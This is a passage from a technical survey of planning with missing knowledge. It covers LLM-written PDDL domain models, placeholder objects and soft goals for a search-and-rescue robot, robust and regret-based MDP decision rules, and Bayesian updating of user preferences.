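*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 language models could write domain files from descriptions of 101 domains. The descriptions named each action and explained its purpose but deliberately left out its preconditions and effects. The files were scored against the correct ones using F1, which falls if the model omits correct entries or adds wrong ones. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6 out of 100 for preconditions and 58.8 for effects. After up to three attempts to correct syntax errors,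 its scores rose to 65.0 and 67.3.

Part of the shortfall came from files that a planning program couldn't read. Only 72.3 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's first attempts were readable, and the averages appear to count the rest as zero. If so, its readable files averaged about 80 for preconditions and 81 for effects.

Hu and colleagues also examined the errors of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by hand. Most were missing preconditions or effects, the same gaps that Nguyen's annotations describe. Scores improved when the descriptions stated the preconditions and effects, so some errors came from the model having to guess what the text left out.

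An earlier study, *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), examined samples of 20 failures. On one set of problems, all 20 sampled failures by Llama-3.1-70B involved syntax errors, some as simple as writing "preconditions" instead of "precondition". GPT models made far fewer syntax errors, but they often gave actions the wrong effects.

Syntax errors are easy to detect because a PDDL parser rejects the file, but an action with a missing precondition is still valid PDDL. In *Agent2World* (2025), only 45.5 per cent of the files that a language model wrote in one attempt were readable, although their text was 82.8 per cent similar to the correct files. Asking another language model to check the content may not help much either. In Hu and colleagues' test, agreement between a language model and human reviewers was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

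Running plans is a better check of a generated model. *SPAR* (2025), which generates action models for drones, tests whether plans made with the generated model work in the correct one, and vice versa. If a plan made with the generated model fails in the correct one, the generated model may lack a precondition or have a false effect. If a correct plan fails in the generated model, that model may have an unnecessary precondition or lack an effect. These tests require the correct model, so they work for a benchmark but not when the correct model is unknown.

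The language models in Hu and colleagues' study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones do better on a related task. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tested language models on writing the description of a particular problem, rather than the actions. In most classical settings, nearly all the files written by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed the operational checks. They varied more in how closely they matched the intended problems, so a planner could solve the problem in a file without solving the intended one.

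Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested how well language models correct faulty action models. They used 12 benchmark domains in which earlier researchers had added or removed preconditions and effects at random. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored an F1 of 0.87 out of 1 using only the faulty file and the meaning of the names in it. But its repairs passed only 82 per cent of the tests, which were plans that should work and plans that should fail. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 92 per cent when it could see the tests. The benchmarks are public, so the language models may have remembered some of the correct files. Random errors may also be easier to spot than the errors a language model makes itself.

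The older, symbolic method in the same study looks for the smallest set of changes that makes the model pass every test. It always succeeds, but it found only 41 per cent of the correct changes, and its F1 was 0.49. Many different models can therefore pass the same tests. When several repairs are equally small, the symbolic method picks one arbitrarily, while a robust planner would keep them all as candidate models.

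### Planning with several versions of a generated model

Some recent systems track uncertainty about generated action models but don't use it to find plans that work under many models. *PSALM-V* (2025) stores a probability for each precondition and effect that a language model has proposed. In each round, it samples one complete action model from these probabilities and gives it to an ordinary planner. The plan therefore has to work only in that model, and the system relies on later rounds to correct mistakes.

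*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes household robots that test uncertain assumptions as they act. A language model proposes hypotheses, such as that pressing a certain button turns on the kitchen light. The planner marks each one as true, false or unknown and adds actions to test those the plan depends on. If a test fails, the robot updates its model and plans again. This is safer than trusting the language model, provided the robot can run the test without doing harm. But if the language model gives no condition for testing a hypothesis, the system assumes it is true.

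Conformant probabilistic planning is still in use. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) applies it to robots with uncertain visual perception. The robot replans if the current plan's estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the next action looks unsafe, or if the plan ends without reaching the goal. This method handles uncertainty about the state of the world but takes the action model as given.

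None of these three systems looks for one plan that works in most versions of a generated action model, but combining existing methods could make this possible. A language model could write five versions of the action model, and the translation in *Domain Concretization from Examples* could give each version a hidden fact and a weight of 1/5. A plan that works in four of the five versions would have a robustness of 0.8.

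That figure would be hard to trust, because versions from the same language model are likely to share mistakes. If all five leave out the same precondition, a plan that violates it can have a robustness of 1 and still fail every time. This is a serious risk, because omissions were the most common kind of error in Hu and colleagues' analysis. A human modeller could still use the disagreements between versions to decide where to add annotations.

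## Goals about objects the planner has not yet found

When a planner looks for a robust plan to move a ball, its candidate models all contain the same known objects, including the ball, and differ only in what the actions do. In the search-and-rescue example, the list of objects is incomplete, because nobody knows how many wounded people there are or which rooms they are in. In the version the group tested, the robot also has to deliver medical supplies to the end of the corridor by a deadline.

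A planner that makes the *closed world assumption*, which treats anything unlisted as false, sends the robot past every door without looking inside. Kambhampati calls this under-sensing. The opposite failure, over-sensing, is searching the whole building before planning, which may leave no time to deliver the supplies. Talamadupula (2014), in *Planning Challenges in Human-Robot Teaming*, adds that someone has to direct the robot to sense particular things in particular places, because it can't simply be commanded to "sense everything".

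Another option is to prepare a separate branch of the plan for everything the robot might find, but Talamadupula rejects this as infeasible. If each of ten rooms may or may not contain a wounded person, there are already 1,024 possible outcomes, and here the planner doesn't even know how many rooms there are.

### The parts of an open world quantified goal

The group's alternative, the open world quantified goal, lets a person tell the planner what might exist, how to check for it and why it matters. The published example, which has five parts, means roughly "wounded people may be in rooms; report as many as possible".

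| Part | In the example | What it tells the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified object | any room *r* | where to look |
| Sensed object | a person *p* | what kind of object to look for |
| Closure condition | the robot has looked for *p* in *r* | when to stop looking |
| Quantified facts | *p* is wounded and is in *r* | which objects the goal applies to |
| Goal | report *p*; soft, reward 100 | why looking is worthwhile |

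The modeller can leave out the facts or the goal but has to include the closure condition, because without it the planner would keep sending the robot back to rooms it had already searched.

The goal must also specify who counts among "all wounded people". Talamadupula distinguishes four readings: those in the rooms known at the start, those in rooms discovered later, those in either, and those in every room of the building. An open world quantified goal has the third meaning. Under the fourth, the planner couldn't check whether it had achieved the goal, because the robot may never find some of the rooms.

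Under the third reading, the goal applies to a room only once the planner knows about it, so the robot has no reason to look for more rooms. This hardly matters in the corridor, where the robot passes the doors on its way to the end, but the robot might never explore a side passage.

### Soft goals and net benefit

A *hard goal* is one that every valid plan must achieve. A *soft goal* is optional, but achieving it earns a reward. In *partial satisfaction planning*, the planner looks for the plan with the highest *net benefit*, which is the total reward of the goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions.

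Suppose reporting a wounded person earns a reward of 100 and costs nothing, while entering a room, looking around and leaving costs 10. If a wounded person is inside, the detour adds 100 − 10 = 90 to the net benefit. If rubble in the doorway raises the cost to 120, the planner skips the room. During its search, the planner estimates the cost of each soft goal and drops those whose cost exceeds their reward.

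Delivering the supplies on time is a hard goal, so no reward for reporting wounded people can justify missing the deadline. If reporting were also a hard goal, the planner would have to plan to look in every known room and report every wounded person found. If one room were blocked, there would then be no valid plan, even for delivering the supplies.

### Planning for a person who may not exist

Soft goals don't solve the whole problem, because a planner can't plan to report a person who isn't on its list. Kambhampati asked how to make a closed-world planner "believe in opportunities sans guarantees". The group's answer was to put an imaginary person on the list. Talamadupula calls this "Tricking the Robot for Profit" in his dissertation defence slides, where he gives the following example.

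1. The robot starts with a plan to move along the corridor in four stages and deliver a medical kit at the end.
2. On the way, its sensors detect a doorway. The planner adds the new room to its map and creates a placeholder, !person1, which it assumes is a wounded person in that room. It also adds a soft goal to report !person1.
3. The planner makes a new plan: go to the door, enter the room, look for !person1, report !person1, leave, continue to the end and deliver the kit.
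4. The robot receives only the part of this plan up to and including the look, because the rest depends on what it finds.
5. After the look, the closure condition is true, and the planner deletes the placeholder and its goal. If the robot has found a real wounded person, that person goes on the list. The planner then plans again.

This lets the group keep using a fast closed-world planner, because the planner always works on an ordinary problem with a complete list of objects. The planner also specifies what the robot's control system should look for, such as doorways, because the robot can't process everything its sensors detect.

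The method is optimistic about the reward but fairly conservative about time. The plan in step 3 includes the report, the exit and the rest of the journey, so the planner sends the robot into a room only if the robot can still meet the deadline after finding someone, and if the room is empty, the robot has time to spare.

Each room has only one placeholder, however many people may be inside, so the planner can also be too pessimistic. If clearing the way into a hospital ward with ten patients has a cost of 150, the planner compares that cost with the reward of 100 for one patient and leaves the ward unsearched.

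### What the robot did in the corridor

*Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) reports 16 trials with a wheeled robot in a corridor with three rooms. The first room contained a green box representing a wounded person, the second contained a blue box representing a healthy person, and the third was empty. The robot learned of each room only when it reached the doorway.

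They varied four things: the deadline for reaching the end of the corridor (100 or 200 time units), whether actions had costs, whether reporting earned a reward, and whether the reporting goal was soft or hard. They ran one trial for each of the 16 combinations. The next table combines trials with and without action costs because the costs did not change the results.

| Reward for reporting | Reporting goal | Deadline 100 | Deadline 200 |
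|---|---|---|---|
| yes | soft | entered room 1 only | entered all three rooms |
| yes | hard | entered room 1, then had no valid plan | entered all three rooms |
| none | soft | entered no rooms | entered no rooms |
| none | hard | entered room 1, then had no valid plan | entered all three rooms |

The robot reported the green box whenever it entered the first room, and it never reported the blue box. With a soft goal and a reward, it searched as many rooms as the deadline allowed. In the second and fourth rows, the reporting goal was hard. After searching the first room, the robot had too little time left to search another, so the planner could no longer find a plan that achieved every hard goal.

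The trials support the claim that the system needs replanning, soft goals and placeholders together. They provide much less evidence about whether it balances costs against rewards well. Varying the action costs was meant partly to show that high sensing costs discourage the robot from searching, but the costs made no difference in any of the eight pairs of trials, apparently because they were always too small to outweigh the reward. The trials also used only one arrangement of boxes and did not compare the system with any other planner.

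Planning was fast, typically taking a few hundred milliseconds or less, and Talamadupula reports that a test with ten doors made no significant difference.

### When some rooms are more likely to be occupied

In these trials, the planner had no information about which rooms were likely to contain someone. An invented example shows what happens when it has some. Four rooms each contain at most one wounded person. As before, a report adds 100 to the plan's score and a look subtracts 10.

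| Room | Chance of a person | Expected net benefit of looking | Net benefit if someone is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −5 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −9 | 90 |
| All four | – | 36 | 360 |

The optimistic planner uses the last column, so it searches all four rooms, for an expected net benefit of 36. Searching only the first two would give 50, and searching none would give 0. Optimism is much better than not searching in this case, but five more rooms like the fourth would lower its expected net benefit to −9.

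The planner looks whenever the cost is less than the reward of 100, but here it should look only when the cost is less than that reward multiplied by the chance of finding someone. The two rules often agree when the reward is very large. If a report were worth 2,000, even a 0.01 chance of finding someone would make a look worth 20, twice its cost, so the robot should search all four rooms. Optimism therefore suits searches with a large reward, such as a search for wounded people, better than those with a small one, such as a search for a missing coffee cup.

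The order of the search matters if time is short, even with a large reward. If there is time to search only one room, the optimistic planner has no basis for choosing the first room over the fourth.

Talamadupula says the method "ignores probabilities" and considers only rewards and costs. He presents this as an advantage when nobody knows the probabilities, as in his rescue scenario, but also lists it as a limitation. In his slides, Kambhampati describes a more ambitious aim, sensing for the goals whose conditions are likely to hold, but the planner doesn't do this.

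Talamadupula compares the method with FF-Replan, a planner for chance outcomes that he describes as assuming the most likely outcome. The comparison is misleading in the four-room example because the optimistic planner assumes the best case, not the most likely one. Rooms 2, 3 and 4 are most likely empty, so a planner that assumed the most likely case would skip all three.

He also describes the general solution. For every set of rooms the robot might search, the planner would find the best plan for each possible result, average the net benefits weighted by the probabilities of the results, and subtract the cost of looking. It would then choose the set with the highest value. In the four-room example, that set is the first two rooms. But with ten rooms, the planner would need an optimal plan for each of 59,049 combinations of a set to search and a result of searching it.

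A modeller could partly account for the probabilities by building them into the rewards. If each type of room had its own goal, with rewards of 50, 20, 5 and 1 in the example, the optimistic planner would search only the first two rooms. But the modeller would have to restore the full reward of 100 as soon as the robot found someone. Otherwise, the planner might not report a person found in the second room, because the cost of reporting could exceed the reward of 20.

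### Planning in several imagined buildings

*Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization* (Kiesel, Burns and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that uses probabilities without considering every possibility. It generates a sample of imaginary buildings consistent with what the robot has seen so far, each with its own layout and wounded people. For each action the robot could take next, the planner works out the best result that could follow in each building and averages these results. The robot takes the action with the best average, and the planner repeats the process using whatever the robot has learned.

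They describe the 2010 method as the special case with a single, optimistic sample. Another difference is that their imaginary buildings include rooms and corridors the robot hasn't discovered, which can give it a reason to explore the side passage.

With accurate probabilities and enough samples, this method leads to the right choices in the four-room example. The robot searches the first room, then the second. The estimated value of searching the third room is −5 for the room itself, plus 0.9 for the small chance that someone is in the fourth. The total is negative, so the robot stops.

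Kiesel and colleagues simulated 100 random buildings, each with 100 locations and at most ten wounded people. They compared their planner with a simple program that explored the building systematically until it had to return. The simple program did slightly better when people were equally likely to be anywhere. The planner did better when people were only in the south or the southwest and it had that information. With 256 samples, the planner's slowest decision in each run averaged 2.7 seconds.

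They also tested a real robot in a corridor about 20 metres long, with three simulated victims and ten trials for each deadline. With a one-minute deadline, the robot found one victim in six trials and none in the other four. With ten minutes, it always found at least one, and it found all three in either two or three trials (the text and the table differ). It returned on time in every trial.

These results show that the method is practical and that information about likely locations helps. Kiesel and colleagues didn't run the 2010 planner on the same problems, so the results don't show how much better the method is than optimism.

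Both methods can undervalue information. Suppose that a heat camera in the corridor would show which of the four rooms are occupied, at a cost of 9. The robot would then enter 0.76 rooms on average, for an expected net benefit of 76 − 7.6 − 9 = 59.4, compared with 50 without the camera. The optimistic planner would never use the camera, because it assumes that every room is occupied. The sampling planner wouldn't use it either, because in each imaginary building it plans the later steps as if it knew where everyone was. It therefore values searching the first room at 63.4 and using the camera at 59.4. Kiesel and colleagues acknowledge that their method disregards the robot's future uncertainty.

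*Abstract Planning for Reactive Robots* (2012) describes another approach, which does most of the planning in advance. It produces a policy, a rule that gives the next action for any situation, and the robot can reuse this policy in new environments. Talamadupula says this work addresses the likelihood of finding people, but Kiesel and colleagues note that it needed four hours of computing for an example with three rooms and didn't handle deadlines, action costs or rewards.

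### Knowing when a list is complete

Research on planning with an incomplete list of objects predates the rescue robot. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) starts from the *open world assumption*, under which any fact the planner has not recorded is unknown rather than false. The planner therefore can't tell which objects a goal about "all" objects covers, or when sensing would only repeat what it already knows.

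The planner XII, which Weld, Golden and Etzioni describe in *The XII Planner*, can record that its knowledge of one area is complete. In the rescue example, once a robot has looked around room 1, it can treat its list of people in that room as complete, while its list for room 2 may still be incomplete. XII uses this *local closed world* information to avoid unnecessary sensing and to achieve goals about all objects of a given kind. It also alternates between planning and acting.

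The closure condition in an open world quantified goal serves a similar purpose for one kind of object in one room. Talamadupula and colleagues call their approach complementary to the older one. They start from a closed-world planner and add objects that may exist, and they support soft goals, which the older work did not. Soft goals matter when time is short because they let a robot leave some rooms unsearched, whereas a hard goal of reporting everyone requires it to establish that its list is complete.

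The slide presentation *What Does a Household Robot Need To Know?* considers a robot that plans again whenever it discovers more objects. It says that no method can guarantee that one of these plans will eventually succeed, even if the task is possible, because the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always give the right answer. It also recommends limiting "all" to known objects, as in "remove all known objects from all known tables". This is close to the reading that Talamadupula chose.

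### Assumptions from language models and uncertain sensors

The household robots of Xiao and colleagues (2026), described earlier, also plan on an assumption, test it and plan again. Because a language model proposes the assumptions, nobody has to write them all in advance. The language model may also provide the usual locations of people or objects, which the optimistic rescue planner lacks. But the system's three labels for an assumption don't show whether its probability is 0.2 or 0.01. The system also doesn't require a closure condition, the test that an open world quantified goal must include.

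The rescue planner also assumes that the robot's sensors are accurate. Talamadupula calls this a "very big approximation", since recognising doors and people from noisy sensor data is difficult. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, the 2026 work on uncertain vision discussed earlier, instead gives the planner probabilities for what the robot sees.

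Those probabilities would also affect when the robot should stop looking. Suppose it misses a wounded person one time in five, and it has found nobody in the first of the four rooms. The chance that someone is there has fallen from 0.5 to 1/6. If a second look is equally reliable and independent of the first, its expected net benefit is 1/6 × 0.8 × 100 − 10, or about 3.3, so the robot should look again. The rescue planner would have deleted the placeholder after the first look. But if the person is hidden behind a desk, looking again from the same place won't help, just as a gripper that can't lift heavy balls will fail again if it retries.

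## Why each gap calls for a different kind of answer

Kambhampati's group argued separately for offering a set of plans, finding one robust plan and planning to sense, but didn't write the three problems in one form. Writing them that way shows why the answers differ and when the answer to one problem should be used for another.

### One form for three problems

Let *x* be the missing fact, which may be the customer's trade-off weight, the true action model or where the wounded people are. The planner has a probability Pr(*x*) for each possible *x*, and U(*p*, *x*) is the value of plan *p* if *x* is true.

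If nobody will learn *x* in time to use it, the planner has to commit to one plan. The best one has the highest average value:

max over *p* of Σ Pr(*x*) · U(*p*, *x*).

For an incomplete action model, U is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails, so this average is the plan's robustness.

If somebody who knows *x* will choose from a set *P* of at most *k* plans, the planner should look for the set with the highest value of

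Σ Pr(*x*) · [max over *p* in *P* of U(*p*, *x*)].

For the courier's customer, U is −V, and the formula gives ICP with the sign reversed. (The weights are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral.)

If the robot can pay for a look that gives a result *o*, the value of looking is

Σ Pr(*o*) · [max over *p* of Σ Pr(*x* | *o*) · U(*p*, *x*)] − cost of the look.

The robot should look if this is higher than the value of the best plan without looking. When several looks are possible, *p* can include the later ones.

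The formulas differ in where the maximum is. One plan has to serve for every *x* when the maximum is outside the sum, but when it is inside, the choice can depend on *x* or on what the look reveals about *x*. Choosing later from the same plans can't lower the average, because the person choosing can always take the plan the planner would have committed to. Decision theorists call any gain in the average the *value of information*.

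### Swapping the conditions

If the courier has to send the parcel before anyone can reach the customer, the customer can't choose from a set of plans, so the planner has to pick one for her. Because V is linear in *w*, a plan's average value over all weights equals its value at the average weight, so the planner only has to find the best plan for that weight. In the seven-plan example with uniform weights, this is p7, which scores 8.5, compared with 7.32 if she could choose from the three plans on the hull. If V weren't linear, the best single plan would be harder to find, but one plan would still be enough.

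The value of letting her choose depends on how unsure the planner is about *w*. If it knows that *w* is 0.5, p7 is the best plan and her choice adds nothing. If *w* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, p7 is still the best single plan and still scores 8.5, but letting her choose between p7 and p1 lowers the average to 4.5.

An incomplete action model can call for a set of plans if someone can tell which plan will work. In the Logistics problem, Nguyen and colleagues gave each manufacturer's robots a 0.3 chance of being able to load heavy containers. Suppose the planner offers two plans, each using a different manufacturer's robots. If nobody can tell which robots can load the containers, the second plan doesn't help and the chance of success stays at 0.3. If a mechanic can tell, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

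She needs to know about only one manufacturer, because she can fall back on the other if the first one's robots don't work. Even an unreliable opinion helps. If she is right about that manufacturer 80 per cent of the time, the chance of success is about 0.43.

A single plan that tries both manufacturers' robots also has a 0.51 chance of succeeding, and it needs no mechanic. The first robot's failure provides the information, and the plan already includes trying the second. This works only under the generous reading, where a failed action changes nothing. The courier's customer has no similar option, because she would have to pay for both the cheap route and the fast one.

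Sensing can also help with an incomplete action model. Suppose backups are impossible but the robot can make a test lift before it sets off. If the test shows whether one manufacturer's robots work, it raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.51, so when a delivery is worth £100, the test is worth up to £21.

The way to handle unknown objects can change too. In the four-room example, a caretaker who told the robot which rooms were occupied before it left could replace the heat camera. Her information would raise the expected net benefit from 50 to 68.4, so asking her is worth up to 18.4. If the robot had no sensors but could leave first-aid kits in the rooms, the planner would have to choose the rooms in advance, just as it must with a robust plan.

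The kind of answer a gap calls for therefore depends on who can settle the question and when, not on the kind of fact that is missing. This is an inference from the group's examples, and the group doesn't draw it itself. The group's pairings are still sensible defaults, because each gap usually comes with the conditions in the next table.

| Gap | What is missing | Who can supply it | When | Solution concept | Cost of a wrong guess |
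|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | how the user ranks the plans | the user | when she sees the plans, before anyone acts | a set of plans | a plan that works but that she likes less than another |
| Action model | some preconditions and effects | usually nobody in advance, though a failed action may reveal them | during execution, perhaps too late | one robust plan | the plan fails |
| Objects | which objects exist, and where | the robot's sensors | partway through the plan, at a price | a plan that includes sensing | a wasted search, or a person left unfound |

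### Where do the probabilities come from?

All three formulas depend on Pr(*x*), which somebody often has to make up. Examples are the default weight of 1/2 for annotations and the uniform distribution that Nguyen and colleagues suggest for trade-off weights. A critic can object that the resulting averages look precise but mostly reflect these defaults.

Default weights can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose plan A fails if one possible precondition is real, and plan B fails if either of two others is. With default weights of 1/2, A has a robustness of 1/2 and B has 1/4. If the modeller instead estimated the weights at 0.8 for A's precondition and 0.1 for each of B's, A would have a robustness of 0.2 and B 0.81.

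How much harm a bad guess does depends on whether anyone can correct it. The customer corrects the planner's guess about how she weighs her priorities when she chooses a plan, provided the set includes one she likes. A robot that overestimates the chance of finding someone in a room wastes one search but discovers its mistake by looking. If it underestimates the chance and passes the door, it never finds out. Invented numbers are most dangerous when the action model is incomplete, because the planner may not learn that they were wrong until the plan fails.

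Some decisions don't depend on the numbers. If failed attempts do no harm and use no time or resources, a plan that tries both manufacturers' robots is at least as likely to succeed as a plan that tries only one, whatever the weights. For others, a rough figure is enough. In the four-room example, the robot only has to know whether the chance of finding someone in each room is above 0.1.

### Planning for the worst case

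One alternative is to drop the probabilities of the possible models and judge each plan by its worst result. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), in which actions have random outcomes with known probabilities and earn rewards. In a *robust* MDP, the modeller doesn't know the outcome probabilities exactly and instead supplies an *uncertainty set* of plausible ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the task as finding

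max over π of [min over *P* of R(π, *P*)],

where π is a policy, *P* is one choice of outcome probabilities from the uncertainty set, and R is the expected total reward. Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the worst *P* for the chosen policy. "Robust" here refers to the guaranteed minimum, whereas Nguyen's robustness is a probability of success.

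The closest match to an incomplete action model is the multi-environment MDP, which the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) covers. It is a finite list of candidate models that have the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in what the actions do.

The worst-case rule and averaging can lead to different choices. For example, a courier firm has ten parcels to take across a river, each with its own rider. A parcel earns £10 if it goes over the bridge and £3 if it goes by the long road. Crossing the bridge may require a permit, which the riders don't have, and a parcel stuck at the bridge earns nothing. All the riders leave at the same time, so none can learn from another's attempt.

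| Plan | Earnings if no permit is required | Earnings if a permit is required | Average at even odds | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten by the bridge | £100 | £0 | £50 | £0 | £30 |
| All ten by the long road | £30 | £30 | £30 | £30 | £70 |
| Seven by the bridge, three by the long road | £79 | £9 | £44 | £9 | £21 |

Averaging favours the bridge whenever the chance that no permit is required is above 0.3, while the worst-case rule favours the long road whatever the chance is. Even if the firm were 99 per cent sure that no permit was required, under the worst-case rule it would send every rider the long way, earning £30 and giving up an expected £69.

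The worst-case rule is even less helpful when a plan can only succeed or fail. In the worst model, neither manufacturer's robots can lift the containers, so every plan fails and trying both manufacturers ranks no higher than doing nothing.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes breaking such ties by selecting, among the policies with the best worst case, one that no other policy dominates. For the two manufacturers, the rule selects the plan that tries both, because it works in every model where a plan with one manufacturer works, and in one more. The rule needs no probabilities, but it wouldn't change the choice in the bridge example, where only the long road has the best worst case.

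### Timing matters in the worst case too

The earlier conclusion about who can settle the question, and when, still holds under the worst-case rule. Suppose the firm knows that exactly one of the two manufacturers makes robots that can lift heavy containers, but not which one. A plan that uses only one manufacturer is not guaranteed to succeed. Offering a plan for each guarantees success only if somebody can tell which plan works. A plan that tries both is guaranteed to succeed, as long as a failed lift does no harm.

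Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to a machine with two buttons. One button always dispenses a part and the other never does, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If the robot ignores the results of earlier presses, its best worst-case strategy is to choose a button at random each time, which produces a part half the time. If it remembers the result of its first press, it can choose the working button every time after that. Over ten presses, it then gets an average of 9.5 parts instead of 5, whichever button works.

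The robot's expected reward also depends on what its imaginary opponent, nature, knows. Suilen and colleagues describe a robot choosing between two actions whose chances of success depend on the same unknown number. Nature can hold the expected reward down to 55 if it sees the robot's action before setting the number, but the robot can expect 75 if nature has to set the number first.

### Minimising regret

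Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, look at the case where the rewards are uncertain. This is closer to the preference gap, since rewards describe what the user wants. They measure a policy's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for the true rewards. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest:

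min over *f* of max over *r* of [max over *g* of (*r* · *g*) − *r* · *f*].

Here *r* lists the reward for each action in each state, and *f* and *g* represent policies by listing how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. So *r* · *f* is the expected total reward of policy *f*.

The same rule works for an uncertain action model. In the bridge example, sending all ten parcels by the bridge could cost the firm £30 compared with the best choice, and sending them all by the long road could cost it £70. Sending seven by the bridge and three by the long road limits the regret to £21, the lowest possible. A planner that averages would never strictly prefer this split, because sending all ten by the route with the higher expected earnings does at least as well on average.

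The rule can also pick a plan that is off the convex hull. In the seven-plan example, it picks p5, which is at most 7 points worse than the best plan, whereas p7 can be 8 points worse.

Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to the worst-case rule for two reasons. First, it guarantees that no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than the chosen policy's greatest regret. Second, it penalises a policy under given rewards only if another policy would have done better under the same rewards. In the worst model for the two manufacturers, for instance, trying both has no regret, because nothing would have worked.

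Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions. A program asked yes-or-no questions about the rewards and computed a new policy after each answer. The minimax regret policies came much closer to the best policy for the true rewards. One version also had better worst-case values than the policies designed to maximise them, except at the start. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions, so the results don't measure the advantage of the regret rule alone.

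Minimising the maximum regret takes more computation than finding the worst-case policy, which requires solving only two linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem. An exact method for minimax regret was practical only on small problems, and an approximation was used for a larger one with 90 states.

Another weakness of the regret rule is that a plan nobody chooses can affect the choice between the others. Suppose the firm can't split the parcels, so minimising regret favours the bridge. A rival whose riders have permits then offers to take over the job and pay the firm £80 if permits are compulsory and £20 if they aren't. The greatest regret is now £80 for the bridge, £70 for the long road and £80 for accepting the offer. The rule therefore switches from the bridge to the long road, even though the firm turns down the offer.

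### Are worst-case plans too cautious?

Critics of the worst-case rule reply that the world usually doesn't work against the planner. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst conditions may be too conservative.

Some of the caution comes from simplifying the uncertainty set. Many methods assume that the worst case can occur separately for each state and action, which is known as *rectangularity*. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that this can make solutions highly conservative. Suppose again that exactly one manufacturer's robots work. If the planner considers the worst case for each manufacturer separately, it allows for both failing, which the firm knows to be impossible. The planner then wrongly concludes that trying both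 offers no guarantee.

Keeping the connection between the two manufacturers avoids this mistake but can make planning much harder. According to Suilen and colleagues, computing the worst-case value of a given policy over convex uncertainty sets takes polynomial time if nature's choices are independent, but is NP-hard in general.

The worst-case rule also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which possibilities belong in the uncertainty set. Every possibility they include counts equally, however unlikely, and the rest don't count at all. If the firm adds the possibility that a flood has closed the long road, every plan has a worst case of £0 and the rule no longer favours any of them.

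Grand-Clément suggests basing the set on confidence intervals around the observed frequencies of each outcome. This is a good reason to use a robust MDP when the modeller has plenty of data. But if she only suspects that an action has a certain precondition, she may have no data from which to estimate either an interval or a probability.

The percentile criterion is a compromise. Regan and Boutilier attribute it to Delage and Mannor and describe it as somewhat less pessimistic than the worst-case rule. It selects the plan with the highest value that the planner can guarantee with a given probability, such as 90 per cent. At that level, the rule chooses the bridge if the chance that no permit is required is 0.95, and the long road if it is 0.85. For plans that either succeed or fail, the criterion amounts to the threshold ρ that Nguyen and colleagues set for robustness. It still needs probabilities,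 but in the bridge example the firm only has to know whether the chance of needing no permit is above 0.9.

Averaging seems the better rule for the firm if it makes many such deliveries and can absorb an occasional loss. Averaging needs only a rough estimate, and the firm can check how low that estimate would have to be to change the decision, which in this case is below 0.3. The worst-case rule makes more sense if one failure would be unacceptable, or if there is a real opponent. Nguyen and colleagues mention security analysts who study a set of possible attack plans because they know little about the attacker's goals or abilities. An attacker who can see the defences will choose the plan that does the most damage, so the defender has good reason to prepare for it.

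## Learning what is missing from users, past plans and execution

A courier firm that sends parcels every day can fill gaps in its planner's knowledge over time, using customers' choices and failed deliveries as evidence of what was missing. For preferences, Kambhampati suggested revising *h*(*w*), the planner's probability distribution over the customer's trade-off weight, after every few interactions.

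### One choice, one update

The planner revises the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each weight by the chance that a customer with that weight would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose *h*(*w*) is uniform and the planner offers the three hull plans from the seven-plan example. If the customer always picks the plan that is best for her, and she picks p7, her weight must be below 0.667. The new distribution is uniform from 0 to 0.667, and the average weight falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

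Real customers make mistakes, so suppose the customer picks her best plan 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time.

| Plan she picks | Weights for which it is best | Their probability before | Their probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| p7 | below 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| p3 | 0.667 to 0.769 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| p1 | above 0.769 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

Of all customers, 0.667 × 0.8 = 0.533 prefer p7 and pick it, and 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.033 pick it by mistake, so a customer who picks p7 really prefers it with probability 0.533/0.567 = 0.94. If she picks p3, the planner should still assign a probability slightly above one half to a mistake, because so few weights make p3 the best plan. If she picked p3 a second time, the probability that she really prefers it would rise to 0.88, provided her mistakes are independent.

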